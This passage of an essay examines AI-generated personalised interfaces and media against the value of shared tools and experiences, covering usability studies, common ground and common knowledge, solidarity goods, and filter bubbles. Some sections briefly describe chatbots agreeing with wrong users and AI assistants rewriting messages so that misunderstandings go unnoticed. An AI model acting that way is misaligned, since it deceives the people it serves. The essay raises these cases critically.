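| 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 120 |
| 2 or less | Never |

The model's speed accounts for only part of this time, however. If one of the five minutes is waiting, a model that answered instantly would cut each use to four minutes and move the break-even point to 30. Moving it much further would also require reducing the time people spend describing and checking. Stored preferences might help with the describing.

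AI can also make fixed tools quicker to learn, so that they save time overall after fewer uses. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested DOMSteer, a system that helps users by altering the live page of an existing program. People finished their tasks in an average of 182 seconds with DOMSteer and 242 seconds with a chat assistant. If similar help halved the learning time in the example, the fixed tool would take less total time after 10 uses. People who already know similar software also need less time to learn.

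The calculation also assumes that people throw the generated tool away after each use. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes making and checking a tool, keeps it, and needs 2 minutes per use. That takes less total time than the fixed tool at any number of uses, and less than generating a new tool each time from the fourth use onwards. So the best case for generation may be a tool that a model makes once for one person, who keeps it long enough to get used to it, rather than Nielsen's disposable interface.

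*TaskArtisan* (2026) compared ordinary chat with generated controls that people could reuse when analysing data. Setting up the analysis took 21.1 minutes with the reusable controls and, by subtraction, about 14 with chat. Together, the two repeated steps that followed took 4.3 minutes with the controls and 7.8 with chat. Total times did not differ significantly. At those rates, the time saved would have made up for the longer set-up after about four repeated steps, twice as many as the study included.

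Most people will also be above the break-even point for some commands and below it for others. Findlater and McGrenere based the menu selections in their study on 20 weeks of an office assistant's work in Word. Three commands accounted for 63% of her 788 selections from the three menus they studied, and she used many others at most twice. It would make sense to keep those three commands where they were and generate an interface for the rare jobs, since she would forget the commands for those before she needed them again.

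### What people would still have to learn

A fixed interface does some teaching just by being visible. A menu shows what a program can do, and a form shows what information it needs. When people face an empty box instead, they have to supply both themselves. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, call this the gulf of envisioning. It has three parts:

- **The capability gap.** People don't know what the system can do, so they don't know what goal to set. The teacher may never think of asking for automatic reminders.
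- **The instruction gap.** People don't know how to put the goal into words. "Who hasn't paid?" leaves it unclear whether a family that has paid half belongs on the list.
- **The intentionality gap.** People don't know what to expect, so they can't easily tell whether a result is good or merely looks finished.

Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since people can say what they want without working out a sequence of commands. But the models may widen the gulf of evaluation, because their output varies and users have to check it. That analysis covered chat with 2023 models, and interfaces that ask questions or offer alternatives have since made the task easier. But the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge.

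People get better at asking. Over their sessions with Maru, participants' requests shrank from about 29 words to 18 as they came to rely on the stored rules. "Because I asked to include safety, it now always includes it," one said. In Kim and colleagues' DITTO study, a participant who normally never asked for changes to a generated page said she made more requests, and more specific ones, after the system showed her which parts could change. These people were still learning a tool, the generator. That is probably worthwhile, since one skill would serve for many tasks, although a new model may respond differently to the same request.

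Checking may be the harder skill. A person who has tested a calculator can trust it from then on, but each newly generated calculator needs a new test. The teacher is also the only person who would notice errors in the list of unpaid families, while a popular spreadsheet program has thousands of users who might notice its errors. *The GenUI Study* (Chen, Knearem and Li, 2025) had 37 people who work on software design, and who knew what a finished interface should look like, use a generator for a week. It summed up the results as "good first draft, tough last mile".

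No interface can remove the difficulty of the task itself. Hutchins and colleagues note that users may call a system hard to use when they lack knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know the difference between a loan's interest rate and its total cost won't know to ask for the total cost, however well the interface suits them.

Some of the learning is also valuable in itself. A middle C is easier to play on a piano than on a violin, but Hutchins and colleagues point out that the violin gives an expert player finer control over the sound. Its difficulty is part of what makes that control possible. They also warn that designers who only let people do what they already do, in terms they already think in, will miss the best use of computers, which is to provide new ways of thinking. Few people wanted to see a whole budget recalculate as they changed one figure until spreadsheets made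 it possible. If a system starts from the user's stated goal, it is not obvious why it would introduce her to a better one.

### Four small apps in ChatGPT

In an October 2026 test for the website Android Authority, Pathak asked ChatGPT's Intelligent UI for four small applications that might replace ones on a phone.

The bill splitter, which ChatGPT made in a couple of seconds, worked well and handled tips and unequal shares. The trip planner was useful too. When the user requested a three-day food trip to Goa, ChatGPT produced a timetable for each day, prompted the user for preferred areas and activities, and then offered a revised plan with a budget for two.

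The Formula 1 app looked sleek but listed only the top three drivers, and it did not update, so Pathak would have had to ask again the following week. The coffee-brewing guide had a helpful recipe, but its timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole guide. Its journal for tasting notes lasted only until the end of the session.

The two successes were jobs that someone does once, while the two failures were things a person would come back to. Pathak concluded that an app needs memory, permanence and reliability. But this was one reviewer making four requests soon after launch, and saving a journal is an ordinary engineering problem that OpenAI could fix. Some failures may be harder to detect. Anybody would notice a timer that didn't work, but they might not realize that their coffee was disappointing because the brewing temperature was ten degrees too low.

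### Do agents make the question moot?

If an AI agent can do the whole job, people may not need any interface for it. The teacher could say "remind the families who haven't paid" and go back to her class. For jobs like this, where she knows what she wants and doesn't care how it happens, agents could spare her more of the work of learning tools than generated screens do.

Johnson and Roberts drew the underlying distinction in *Direct manipulation*, when graphical screens were still fairly new. Systems that people operate by handling objects on a screen encourage them to think of the computer as a tool, while systems they talk to encourage them to think of it as an assistant. People don't need to learn the tools an assistant uses, but they still face the gulf of evaluation, the work of finding out what the system has done and whether it is what they wanted. If one family paid in cash and the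 agent had no record of it, the teacher would want to find out before the agent sent the reminder. She would still need an interface for that, such as a list with a button for approving it.

*Beyond Chat and Clicks* also found that people using DOMSteer completed tasks significantly more accurately than an autonomous agent did. Agents are improving quickly, so that result may not hold for long.

People would still need to tell a more accurate agent what to do, and they often find out what they want by looking, as DITTO's users did. Someone choosing an apartment may discover, after sorting a few dozen by price, that she cares more about her commute. If an agent had returned only the best apartment under her original instructions, she would not have discovered this. People also draw, play games and edit photographs because they enjoy it.

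Agents will probably take over many routine operations, and people will spend more of their time choosing and approving. They will do these tasks repeatedly, so there is still a reason to keep the layout the same. A teacher who approves reminders every Friday will want the button to be where it was last week, especially if pressing the one beside it would cancel the trip.

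## What do shared tools and experiences give people?

A stable layout helps the person who uses it, and if several people share it, they can also help one another. Suppose the teacher collecting money for a school trip falls ill and a colleague takes over. If both know the school's spreadsheet program, the teacher can say over the phone, "Sort by the third column and look for the blanks." If a model generated the payment list for her alone, she first has to ask what her colleague can see.

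### Working on the same screen

In the 1980s, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built a meeting room where two to six people worked together on networked computers. *WYSIWIS Revised* (Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues, 1987) describes the principle behind it, "What You See Is What I See". In its strict form, everyone sees exactly the same image and where each person is pointing, much as they would at a chalkboard.

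Strict sharing was a nuisance. Several moving cursors distracted everybody. If someone closed a window to clear space, it came back as soon as a colleague changed something in it. Enlarging a shared window could cover another person's private notes. The researchers concluded that sharing was "crucial, yet too inflexible when strictly enforced", and they loosened it in four ways.

| Strict sharing | Looser sharing |
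|---|---|
| Everything on the screen is common | People have private windows beside the public ones |
| Every change appears at once | Others see a piece of text when its writer has finished it |
| The whole group shares every view | A few people can share a window among themselves |
| The images are identical | People can move, shrink or highlight windows on their own screens |

This looser sharing makes it harder for people to point things out to each other. In the first version of one tool, the remote pointer used fixed screen coordinates, but the items people wanted to point to moved with their windows, so an arrow could land on the wrong part of a colleague's display. "Click the button on the left" fails for the same reason when two layouts differ. Stefik and colleagues proposed labeling the windows so that people could refer to them by name. They also proposed a pointer that would open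 the relevant window on everyone's screen when the whole group needed to look at it.

Their evidence came from using their own tools for some months, and they ran no controlled comparison. But other designers took the same approach. *Sharing Fisheye Views in Relaxed-WYSIWIS Groupware Applications* (Greenberg and Gutwin, 1995) reported that conferencing systems were moving towards letting people look at different parts of a common workspace.

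In all these systems, people still shared the same objects. A colleague might see a window smaller or in another corner, but it was the same window with the same text. Generated interfaces can remove these shared objects too. A family that has paid half might appear on only one of two lists, the teacher's list of "unpaid" families or her colleague's list of "payments due", and then no label or pointer would help.

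People can make up for a missing shared view by talking, but it takes time. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments in which pairs worked on a visual task together. When researchers reduced what both partners could see, the partners talked more, described things in more detail and took longer to finish. In a study of remote bicycle repair, helpers did better beside the person doing the repair than on an audio or video link, and adding video to the audio made no significant difference. A shared view of the work is often more useful than a view of the other person's face.

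### Learning from colleagues

People learn much of what they know about software from someone nearby. *Using studies of collaborative activity in physical environments* (Twidale and Nichols) describes a small study of a university library in which many students learned to use the catalogue by clustering round one screen or leaning across to a friend's. *Over the Shoulder Learning* (Twidale, 2005) examines this kind of help among office colleagues. People find it hard to put what they do on a graphical screen into words, so they use the screen itself to explain. Twidale argues that while they do this, "all computer systems are at least temporarily collaborative applications".

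A helper whose own screen looks quite different can still look at the other person's, but she also needs to recognise what she sees. After years with a program, she knows which menu contains the command. If a model made the page that morning, she has only her general good sense to go on, and what she works out may not help the next person who asks. Likewise, one manual can serve everybody who has the same program, whereas instructions for a generated page might serve one person for a week.

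Supporters of generated tools can fairly reply that people will need less help if the tools are simple, and that they can ask the model what a button does. They could also send a colleague a copy of the tool, which would make it shared again. A colleague's knowledge of the work is harder to replace. She can explain that the school office records cash payments a week late, which nobody has told the model. People also learn by accident, when they notice a colleague doing something quickly that they do slowly. If their tools differ, they can still copy the request that produced the colleague's tool, but they have to think to ask for it.

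Apart from tool use, shared experience helps people in at least four ways: it makes conversation easier, lets them act together, makes some things more enjoyable, and lets them make decisions as a public.

### Conversation that takes less effort

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account of how people build common ground, a process they called grounding. One person presents something, and the other shows that they have understood it by nodding, answering or carrying on. The two keep doing this until they understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

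*An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice mentions a building with a picture on its wall. Bob replies, "Ah, the street art near the station," and Alice says yes. They have now agreed which building they mean. They have also agreed, without discussing it, that the picture is art, since Alice could have objected that it was vandalism but didn't.

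According to Clark and Brennan, people try to keep their joint effort low. Offering a rough phrase and seeing whether the other person understands it is often easier than composing a perfect description. Poelitz and colleagues summarise experiments from the 1960s in which pairs of people described unfamiliar shapes to each other over the telephone. The descriptions got shorter because each pair developed its own shorthand. So people can build common ground within a single conversation, as long as they have the same object to talk about.

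Speakers also have to guess what the other person already knows, and later experiments found that they overestimate it. This usually does little harm because a puzzled reply prompts a correction, but the mistake can go unnoticed if nobody is puzzled. Suppose two colleagues have each read a different AI summary of the same report, and only one summary mentioned job cuts. They might agree that the report was "tougher than expected" and think they have discussed it, without realizing that only one of them knows about the cuts.

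Only the people talking need to share an experience for it to make their conversation easier. If a couple watch the same series, a stranger watching it too doesn't help them talk to each other. A wider common culture adds topics that people can discuss with strangers without first having to build up shared experience.

### Acting together

Common ground helps two people understand each other. To act together, people may also need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ye and colleagues take an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In Andersen's tale, all the townspeople could see that the emperor was naked, but they couldn't count on each other to know it until a child said so aloud.

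Consider two tenants, Maya and Tom, whose heating has failed. If both refuse to pay the rent, the landlord will repair it, which is worth 2 to each of them. A tenant who refuses alone risks eviction, which costs 8. Paying as usual is worth 0. If Maya thinks Tom will refuse with probability $p$, she gains on average by refusing only if

$$2p - 8(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.8.$$

An organiser now announces at a meeting, "We stop paying on Friday." Maya hears it, sees Tom hear it, and sees that he has noticed her. If each knows that the other wants the heating fixed, both can be confident enough to refuse to pay.

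Suppose instead that the organiser sends each of them the same message privately. Maya thinks there is a 70% chance that Tom has read his. Even if he would certainly refuse after reading it, her average result from refusing is 2 × 0.7 − 8 × 0.3 = −1, so she pays. Tom reasons the same way, so both of them pay even though they both know the date.

If Maya then learns that Tom has read his message, that doesn't help much, because Tom still doesn't know that she has read hers. He will therefore pay, and Maya can work that out. A confirmation from her would reassure him, but she might then wonder whether it had arrived. Full common knowledge would take an endless chain of such steps, which nobody can think through.

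People manage without the chain because some events are obviously public. Ye and colleagues set out three conditions, which Clark developed from the work of the philosopher David Lewis. Something is common ground if:

1. everyone has the information that a certain event took place;
2. the event indicates to everyone that everyone has that information; and
3. the event indicates to everyone the fact in question.

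The meeting satisfies all three. The private messages fail the second, although they contain the same sentence. They could still work if people trusted them enough. If Maya and Tom had each been 95% sure that the other had read the message and would act on it, refusing would have been worth 1.5 on average. But AI assistants that filter or rewrite messages could lower that confidence. Even a group message that shows both names is less reassuring if Tom's assistant may have left out the date.

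The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this reasoning to public life in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone present or watching knows that many others are too. A company whose product is worth buying only if other people buy it therefore has a reason to advertise during the Super Bowl, the championship game of professional American football.

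Large groups can sometimes reach common ground without any announcement. Ye and colleagues simulated a population in which one individual at a time passed an item, such as a slang word, to another, and each individual kept a running estimate of which items others knew. These exchanges alone could bring the whole population to the same common ground. With more competing items, the population was more likely to split into clusters, especially when senders could usually see how the receiver had responded. When there were many items and senders took silence for agreement, there was hardly any common ground.

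Media generated for individuals would presumably add more competing items. But the simulation used no data from real people, so it shows only that such splits can happen.

### Enjoyment that grows with the audience

*Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) defines a solidarity good as something people value more when more people enjoy it, such as a popular film or the Super Bowl. A solitary good, such as a morning coffee, is worth the same however many others have one. An exclusivity good, such as a remote beach house, loses value as others get access to it. The categories depend on the person as well as the thing, since some people give parties for the Super Bowl and others prefer to watch it alone.

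Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give several reasons why people value something more when others share it. People can talk about a programme at work the next day, its popularity reassures them that liking it is respectable, and watching it may improve their reputation. Some like knowing that others are watching too, even if they never discuss it.

A private series could therefore suit someone better and still be worth less to them. Suppose a series that anyone can watch is worth 6 to each of a group of friends, plus up to 4 for talking about it, in proportion to how many of the others watch. A series that a model generates to one friend's taste is worth 8 to that friend, and nobody else sees it. If all of them watch the common series, each gets 10 and has no reason to switch. The private series becomes better for a person once fewer than half of their friends watch the common one. If they all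 switch to private series, each gets 8, and they could be stuck there even though they would all prefer to go back, because anyone who returned alone would get only 6.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit expect this kind of problem with solidarity goods. People acting separately may fail to reach the best arrangement, though once they reach it they may stay without further encouragement. But the conclusion depends on how good the private series is. If it were worth 11, people would be right to prefer it even if all their friends watched the common one.

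### The person who saw the better film

An experiment in *The Unforeseen Costs of Extraordinary Experience* (Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson, 2014) suggests that people overlook the social side of such choices. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Share Our “Epic” Moments May Leave Us Feeling Left Out*, 68 people came to a laboratory in groups of four. In each group, one person watched a video of a street magician that earlier viewers had rated four stars, while the other three watched an animation rated two stars. Everyone knew who was watching what. Each group then talked for five minutes about whatever they liked.

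Participants rated how they felt from 1 to 100 before and after the conversation, according to Pacific Standard's *Savor Extraordinary Experiences, Feel Worse Afterward*. Afterward, the people who had seen the magician felt worse than those who had seen the animation, because they had felt left out. In two further studies, people who imagined themselves or someone else in this situation wrongly expected the person with the better film to feel better throughout and to talk more.

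The experiment applies only loosely to media made for one person. One person in each group of four saw the magician, only 17 people in all. Their film was better as well as different, so envy may have played a part. Each of them also talked with three people who had all seen the same film. The experiment did not test groups in which all four watched different films. Nobody in such a group would have been the odd one out, though they might have had less to talk about. The conversation was also short and came straight after the films, when the films were the obvious topic, whereas old friends would have had other things to discuss.

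Later work by the same three psychologists suggests a simpler reason why the odd one out might struggle. In *The Novelty Penalty*, listeners enjoyed stories about experiences they had already had much more than stories about new ones, although both they and the speakers had predicted the opposite. Storytellers leave a lot out, and listeners who have had the same experience can fill in the gaps. Cooney told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that conversations "naturally drift back" towards familiar things. The novelty penalty should be smaller for a skilled storyteller, or for anyone who can show the film instead of describing it.

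### Do shared experiences feel stronger?

Boothby, Clark and Bargh (2014), in *Shared Experiences Are Amplified*, tested whether sharing an experience changes it while it is happening. The New Republic's *Shared Experiences Make Them More Enjoyable* describes their two studies. In the first, 23 students each tasted two pieces of chocolate from the same bar while sitting beside someone who was secretly working for the researchers. The other person ate chocolate too during one tasting and looked through a booklet of paintings during the other. Neither spoke. The students liked the chocolate more, and found it more flavourful, when the other person was also eating it.

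The second study used an unpleasantly strong chocolate, and the students liked it less when they shared the experience. Sharing seemed to intensify the experience, whether it was good or bad, perhaps because people became more absorbed in what they were tasting.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Jolly, Tamir and colleagues (2019), in *Wanting without enjoying*, report seven experiments with short videos in which sharing made no significant difference to how people felt. In one, 41 people who had come with a friend watched funny clips in separate rooms. They rated the clips 2.95 out of 5 when they believed the friend was watching the same one, and 2.91 when they believed the friend was watching a different one. Watching in company did not make sad films feel sadder either.

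Yet people wanted to share. In three of the experiments, they chose before each clip whether to watch it at the same time as their partner, and each option paid between 1 and 3 cents. When the pay was equal, they chose to share 84% to 89% of the time. Overall, they gave up 19% to 36% of what they could have earned. They did this even when they knew both would see every clip by the end, so having things to talk about wasn't their only reason. The amounts were tiny, though, and people might not give up much more money for company when watching on an ordinary evening.

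The results may conflict because Jolly and colleagues kept contact between partners to a minimum, with separate rooms or a divider, which they suggest may have removed the effect. *Behavioral and EEG Measures Show no Amplifying Effects of Shared Attention* (Mairon, Nahum and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for doubt. People counted pictures of flowers less accurately beside another person doing the same task than alone (86% against 94%), and they remembered other pictures equally well either way. But the study didn't ask people how they felt.

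The evidence that people want to share experiences looks stronger than the evidence that sharing intensifies them. All these experiments involved two people, so neither finding depends on a large audience.

### A public that can decide together

People who live under the same laws have to make some decisions together, including with people they will never meet. Suppose a town council plans to close the high street to cars. One resident's assistant describes the plan as a safer shopping street, and another's describes it as a loss of parking. Both descriptions are accurate, and the residents can have a useful argument once they realise they are talking about the same plan. But if only one description mentions the exemption for disabled drivers, they may spend the argument on whether disabled drivers can still use the street, which the text of the plan would settle.

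In *The Human Condition* (1958), the philosopher Hannah Arendt compared the common world to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it. Each person sees it from a different place. Arendt thought the common world would come to an end if people could see it in only one way. On this view, a public needs both the same things to look at and different perspectives on them.

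Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit make an argument that is more about feeling than information. They suggest that national celebrations and other widely shared experiences act as "social glue". People who have had them may come to see strangers as fellow citizens and be readier to help them. They present this as a possibility, and it's easy to exaggerate. Watching the same football final might make a country's citizens friendlier the next morning, but it wouldn't inform them about public issues such as the budget.

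The only information a public needs to share may be the text of a proposal, the rules for deciding on it and the result. When an electoral commission announces a winner, the result becomes common knowledge among millions of people, who can read quite different commentary and still agree about who takes office.

### When sharing excludes people

Common culture has often meant the majority's culture. A country that makes Christmas Day a public holiday gives most people a celebration to share, but families of other faiths may have to ask for time off for their own. In Cooney's experiment, one person in four felt left out for five minutes. Someone whose language, religion or taste differs from the majority's can feel left out for years, and would feel it more if the majority shared more with each other.

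Solidarity goods also give people a motive to pressure others to take part, for example when a festival is better if everybody attends. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention methods ranging from psychological pressure to physical force, and note that states have sometimes joined in. They also describe fraternity goods, which people value more when members of their own group take part and less when outsiders do, so these goods can unite a group by excluding others.

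Personalisation can give people more in common when some of them can't use the version meant for everyone. The woman in the Supple study could do certain tasks only with the dialog boxes that Supple fitted to her, so they gave her more in common with her colleagues. Similarly, a notice about the high street in five languages gives a town more common knowledge than one that a fifth of its residents can't read.

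But this argument supports less personalisation than it may seem to, because minority cultures are shared too. A speaker of a small language gains something from a film that a model generates in that language, and gains more if other speakers see the same film. Making a different film for each speaker would free them from the majority's culture, but it would not give them a shared culture of their own.

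### How much sharing each good requires

Many of these goods need only a few people. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call something a partnership good if its value depends only on particular people, such as a spouse or six friends. Even when a good needs a crowd, the benefit can level off as the crowd grows. Viewers of a presidential debate may want to know that millions are watching but not care how many millions.

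| What people gain | Who has to share | What has to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a tool | The helper and the learner | The controls they are discussing, or one screen that both can see |
| Easier conversation | The people talking | Enough of the subject for them to notice a misunderstanding |
| Acting together | Everyone whose help the plan needs | A short message that each knows the others have received |
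| Enjoyment | Often a few friends, and for some events a large crowd | The thing itself, sometimes at the same moment |
| Deciding as a public | Everyone with a say | The proposal, the rules and the result |

Acting together and deciding as a public are the hardest to provide, because one group of friends can't supply them for a whole town. They also take up the least of anyone's day. A resident could spend every evening with private media and still help decide about the high street, as long as she and her neighbours can find the same plan and know it is the same one. Her copy could be in large type or another language.

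## Why might generated media isolate people?

The worry that personalised media would make people lose their common experience began with newspapers, long before AI models could generate media. It has grown as the technology has moved from choosing what people see to making it.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In *Less Is More*, a chapter of *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995) described a newspaper as "an interface to news" and proposed fitting it to the reader. Software would read every newspaper, follow every broadcast and write a personal summary, "printed in an edition of one". Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, called this paper the Daily Me.

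Negroponte didn't think people would want personalised news all the time. On a Sunday afternoon they might prefer a less personalised paper, which he called the Daily Us, with a crossword and stories they didn't know would interest them. He imagined a knob, like a volume control, that would let them turn personalisation up or down.

In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2001) used a thought experiment to consider what would happen if everyone had complete control over what they saw. Someone who reads a general newspaper comes across stories they would never have picked, perhaps about endangered species in Madagascar, and sees the same front page as many other people. With complete control, people could lose both the unchosen stories and the shared front page. Sunstein argued that a diverse democracy needs such unchosen encounters and common experiences, because without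 them citizens will find it harder to solve shared problems or even to understand one another. In an exchange of letters with the journalist Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Sunstein denied suggesting that most people were using the internet to narrow their horizons.

*Cause for Concern*, an extract from Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes filters that companies choose for people, whereas readers of the Daily Me choose their own. Google, Facebook and others use what a person and similar people have liked to predict what that person will want. Pariser contrasted the result with a cable channel about golf, which has other viewers who know what kind of channel it is and decided to watch it. A person in a filter bubble is alone, can't see the assumptions behind the filter and never chose to enter the bubble. One of Pariser's friends got investment news about the oil company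 BP and didn't know why, since she wasn't a stockbroker.

### From choosing items to making them

A filter can only choose from items that other people can see too, so "alone" was an exaggeration. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles and a filter gives each of 1,000 readers ten of them at random. Two readers will have one article in common on average, and about two-thirds of pairs will have at least one. Each article will have about 100 readers. Any of them can send a friend the link or point out a mistake, which the author can then correct for everyone.

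Suppose a model writes ten articles for each of 1,000 readers. Each of the 10,000 articles has only one reader, so no two people have read the same thing. If an article contains a mistake, only one person could notice it.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu centre their argument on this step in *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, published in Scientific American in 2024. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme, with actors playing his friends. Bergstrom and Ogbunu expect personalised AI to put everyone in a similar position. "Why generate the same article for two different people," they ask, when a model can easily write two? In their example, a model would write articles about Ohio State's college football team for a single fan, produce podcasts that sound like sports radio, and perhaps invent scandals about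 a rival. The fan's picture of college football would then no longer match anyone else's, even that of other Ohio State fans.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu are right that cost is no longer a good reason to give every fan the same article. But fans may want the same article, since part of the pleasure of following a team is arguing about it with other people. Personalized articles would also still be about the same matches, which tens of thousands of people watch from the stands. Bergstrom and Ogbunu conclude that society will be "utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions". That would follow only if private versions replaced the council's plan, the ballot paper and the announced result, as well as the commentary on them.

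Bergstrom and West make a similar case in their online lesson *Your Own Private Truman Show*, but they allow that personalised AI may not take off, because people may care too much about authenticity. They also expect chatbots to agree with users who are wrong, since people dislike being contradicted. Sunstein warned that like-minded people who talk to one another tend to end up with more extreme versions of their original opinions, partly because they hear so many arguments on one side. This can happen with filtered media, but somebody alone with privately generated media has no such group. An agreeable chatbot could supply the one-sided arguments instead.

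### Rewriting the pages people share

A model can also give each reader a different version of an existing web page. *Evaluating Personalised Generative User Interfaces on an AI Mediated Web* (O'Hagan, 2026) describes WebPerceptor, a browser plugin that sends a page's text to a language model with an instruction from the user, then replaces or adds to the original text. The result looks like the page its author published. Someone who struggles with legal English could ask for plain language, and someone else could have every news story rewritten to favour their party. O'Hagan calls a web read this way an "AI Mediated Web".

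Publishers could do the rewriting instead. O'Hagan imagines a news site with four versions of an article, a moderate and an extreme one for left-wing readers and the same for right-wing readers, which it would serve according to each visitor's profile. If 1,000 readers split evenly, 250 would read each version, so more people would read the same text than with a plugin that rewrites the page differently for everyone. But they might not know that the other versions existed, whereas someone who wrote the plugin's instruction knows there is an original and can switch the plugin off to read it. If the plugin's maker writes the instruction and keeps it secret, each user reads a different version and might not know how it differs from the original.

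Filters choose which items each person sees but don't change them. On a mediated web, software can also rewrite the items for each person, so two people who open the same address can no longer assume that they have read the same words.

### Filter Babel

*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) includes a short story about a woman for whom AI generates everything she reads and watches. She adores a novelist whom a model invented for her, so nobody else has heard of him. When a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster, she remembers seeing one but doesn't ask whether it was the same film. That evening she turns down a dinner invitation because she could only talk about things nobody else has seen. She isn't lonely, because an AI companion asks about her day and discusses her favourite detective with her.

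Sarkar argues that people who live like this may lose more than topics of conversation:

1. Words get many of their associations from people's experiences.
2. If models generate most of what each person experiences, each person's words will come to have private associations.
3. AI assistants translate every message into the style its recipient prefers, so conversations still run smoothly.
4. Because conversations run smoothly, people get no sign that they mean different things by the same words.
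5. They therefore believe that they understand each other when they do not.

Suppose one manager has spent years watching generated dramas in which loyal friends tell each other hard truths, while another has watched dramas in which loyal friends keep each other's secrets. The two agree to promote the most loyal person on the team, but each has a different employee in mind.

Sarkar finds a precedent in Milan Kundera's novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*. The lovers Franz and Sabina attach different meanings to words such as "fidelity" and "music" because they have lived different lives.

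### Would people stop understanding each other?

Sarkar says that people in this position would have private languages, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the passage Sarkar quotes, the words of a private language refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand them, even in principle. Wittgenstein introduced the idea to argue that such a language is impossible. A generated film isn't private in this strong sense, because its only viewer could show it to a friend or describe the plot.

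The translators are a further difficulty, because no AI could translate a word that only its speaker could understand. Sarkar would answer that the translation only appears to succeed, but then people would often notice the failure when they had to act on it. The two managers, for example, will discover that they disagree as soon as one of them names an employee.

So the argument supports the weaker conclusion that people's words will have more associations that others don't share. This is already true of people who grew up in different countries, or who met late in life as Franz and Sabina did. They have to explain themselves more, but they can usually do it.

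People would also still share much that isn't media. Schudson replied to Sunstein in *Shaking Hands* that Americans have bodies, feel pain and fear death, and that most of them have similar schooling, the same holidays and the same fast-food restaurants. "What people share they do not share only from the neck up," Schudson wrote, and judged Sunstein's concern exaggerated but not misplaced. Schudson wrote this before smartphones, when it was easier to say that people live little of their lives through the media. Still, the woman in Sarkar's story has a job, colleagues and a train to catch, and her word for "late" gets its meaning from that train.

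Sarkar accepts that wars, pandemics and economic shocks will still happen to everyone, but argues that people will interpret them through private and largely fictional frames of reference. That seems plausible for a distant war, but less so for a flood in one's own street, where neighbours have to agree on what is happening before they can respond together.

The claim about AI translators is the most convincing, and it doesn't depend on private media. When assistants rewrite people's messages, they can remove the puzzled replies that would normally expose a misunderstanding. Suppose an engineer writes, "I have serious doubts about Friday," and her manager's assistant changes this to "Friday will be a stretch." He replies that he likes her ambition, and her assistant changes that to "Thanks for letting me know." Neither is puzzled, so the misunderstanding goes unnoticed. This can happen even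 though they use words in the same way and may have watched the same television for years.

Sarkar suggests testing the argument with pairs of people whose media had diverged through long use of personalised generation. AI would mediate their conversations, and researchers would check whether the two people drew different conclusions from exchanges that both thought had gone well. A fair test would also need pairs with ordinary media habits and the same AI mediation, because the mediation alone might produce the effect.

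### Three futures for shared belief

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) consider what may happen to shared reality as people form beliefs in long conversations with chatbots. They too fear that people will end up alone with an AI, though they aren't writing about interfaces. Shanahan works for Google's parent company, and Pollak and Morrin have received research funding from OpenAI.

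In atomisation, the worst of the three futures, each person and their AI have their own standards of evidence. This goes further than seeing different articles. Two neighbours who have read conflicting accounts of a plan for the high street can look up the plan, but that settles their disagreement only if both accept the council's text as genuine.

Pollak and colleagues call a less extreme possibility "paracosm proliferation". A paracosm is a detailed imaginary world, like those the Brontë siblings invented as children. In this future, people gather in many small subcultures, each with its own picture of reality and none large enough to support a common public life. The most hopeful future is "cosmopoiesis", in which some of the new ideas spread so widely that laws and institutions adapt to them. People would then share standards of evidence again, or at least a way of describing their disagreements.

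They don't estimate how likely each future is, but their examples fit the small subcultures better than atomisation. They describe online "spiral" communities, which formed around the idea of a digital awakening. People developed their ideas in private conversations with chatbots, posted the results and found others who had written much the same thing. Many had arrived at the same images, such as spirals and mirrors, presumably in part because the models have similar tendencies. So what a model generates for one person may not be unique, and that person may want to share it.

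### A separate world for each person

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes separate worlds as a solution to a problem in AI safety. To make a very powerful AI act on human values, researchers would have to learn what each person values, combine those values in a way everyone could accept, and build a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy thinks it is probably impossible to combine people's values without sacrificing somebody's interests, and suggests that a superintelligent AI instead give each person a simulated universe that nobody could tell from the real one. The AI would keep adjusting each universe to that person's values. Two residents who disagreed about cars on their high street could each have the street they wanted.

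People could choose danger and hardship in their universes, and undo actions they regretted. They could visit one another, or share a universe if they accepted that it would suit each of them less well, with a "divorce" option if it went badly. If the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, and that a superintelligence would still have to divide resources among the universes. Dividing resources brings back part of the original problem, since people may disagree about who should get how much.

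Separation also can't satisfy wishes about other people. A mother who wants her grown-up son to visit doesn't want a simulation of him, and if he would rather stay in his own universe, one of them won't get what they want. Yampolskiy claims that the scheme would be better for everyone except those who want others to get less of what they value, but that exception leaves out people like the mother, whose wishes about others come from affection.

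The idea is easier to accept in a milder form. If two sisters like different films, each can have one generated to her taste, and neither loses much on most evenings.

### The experience machine

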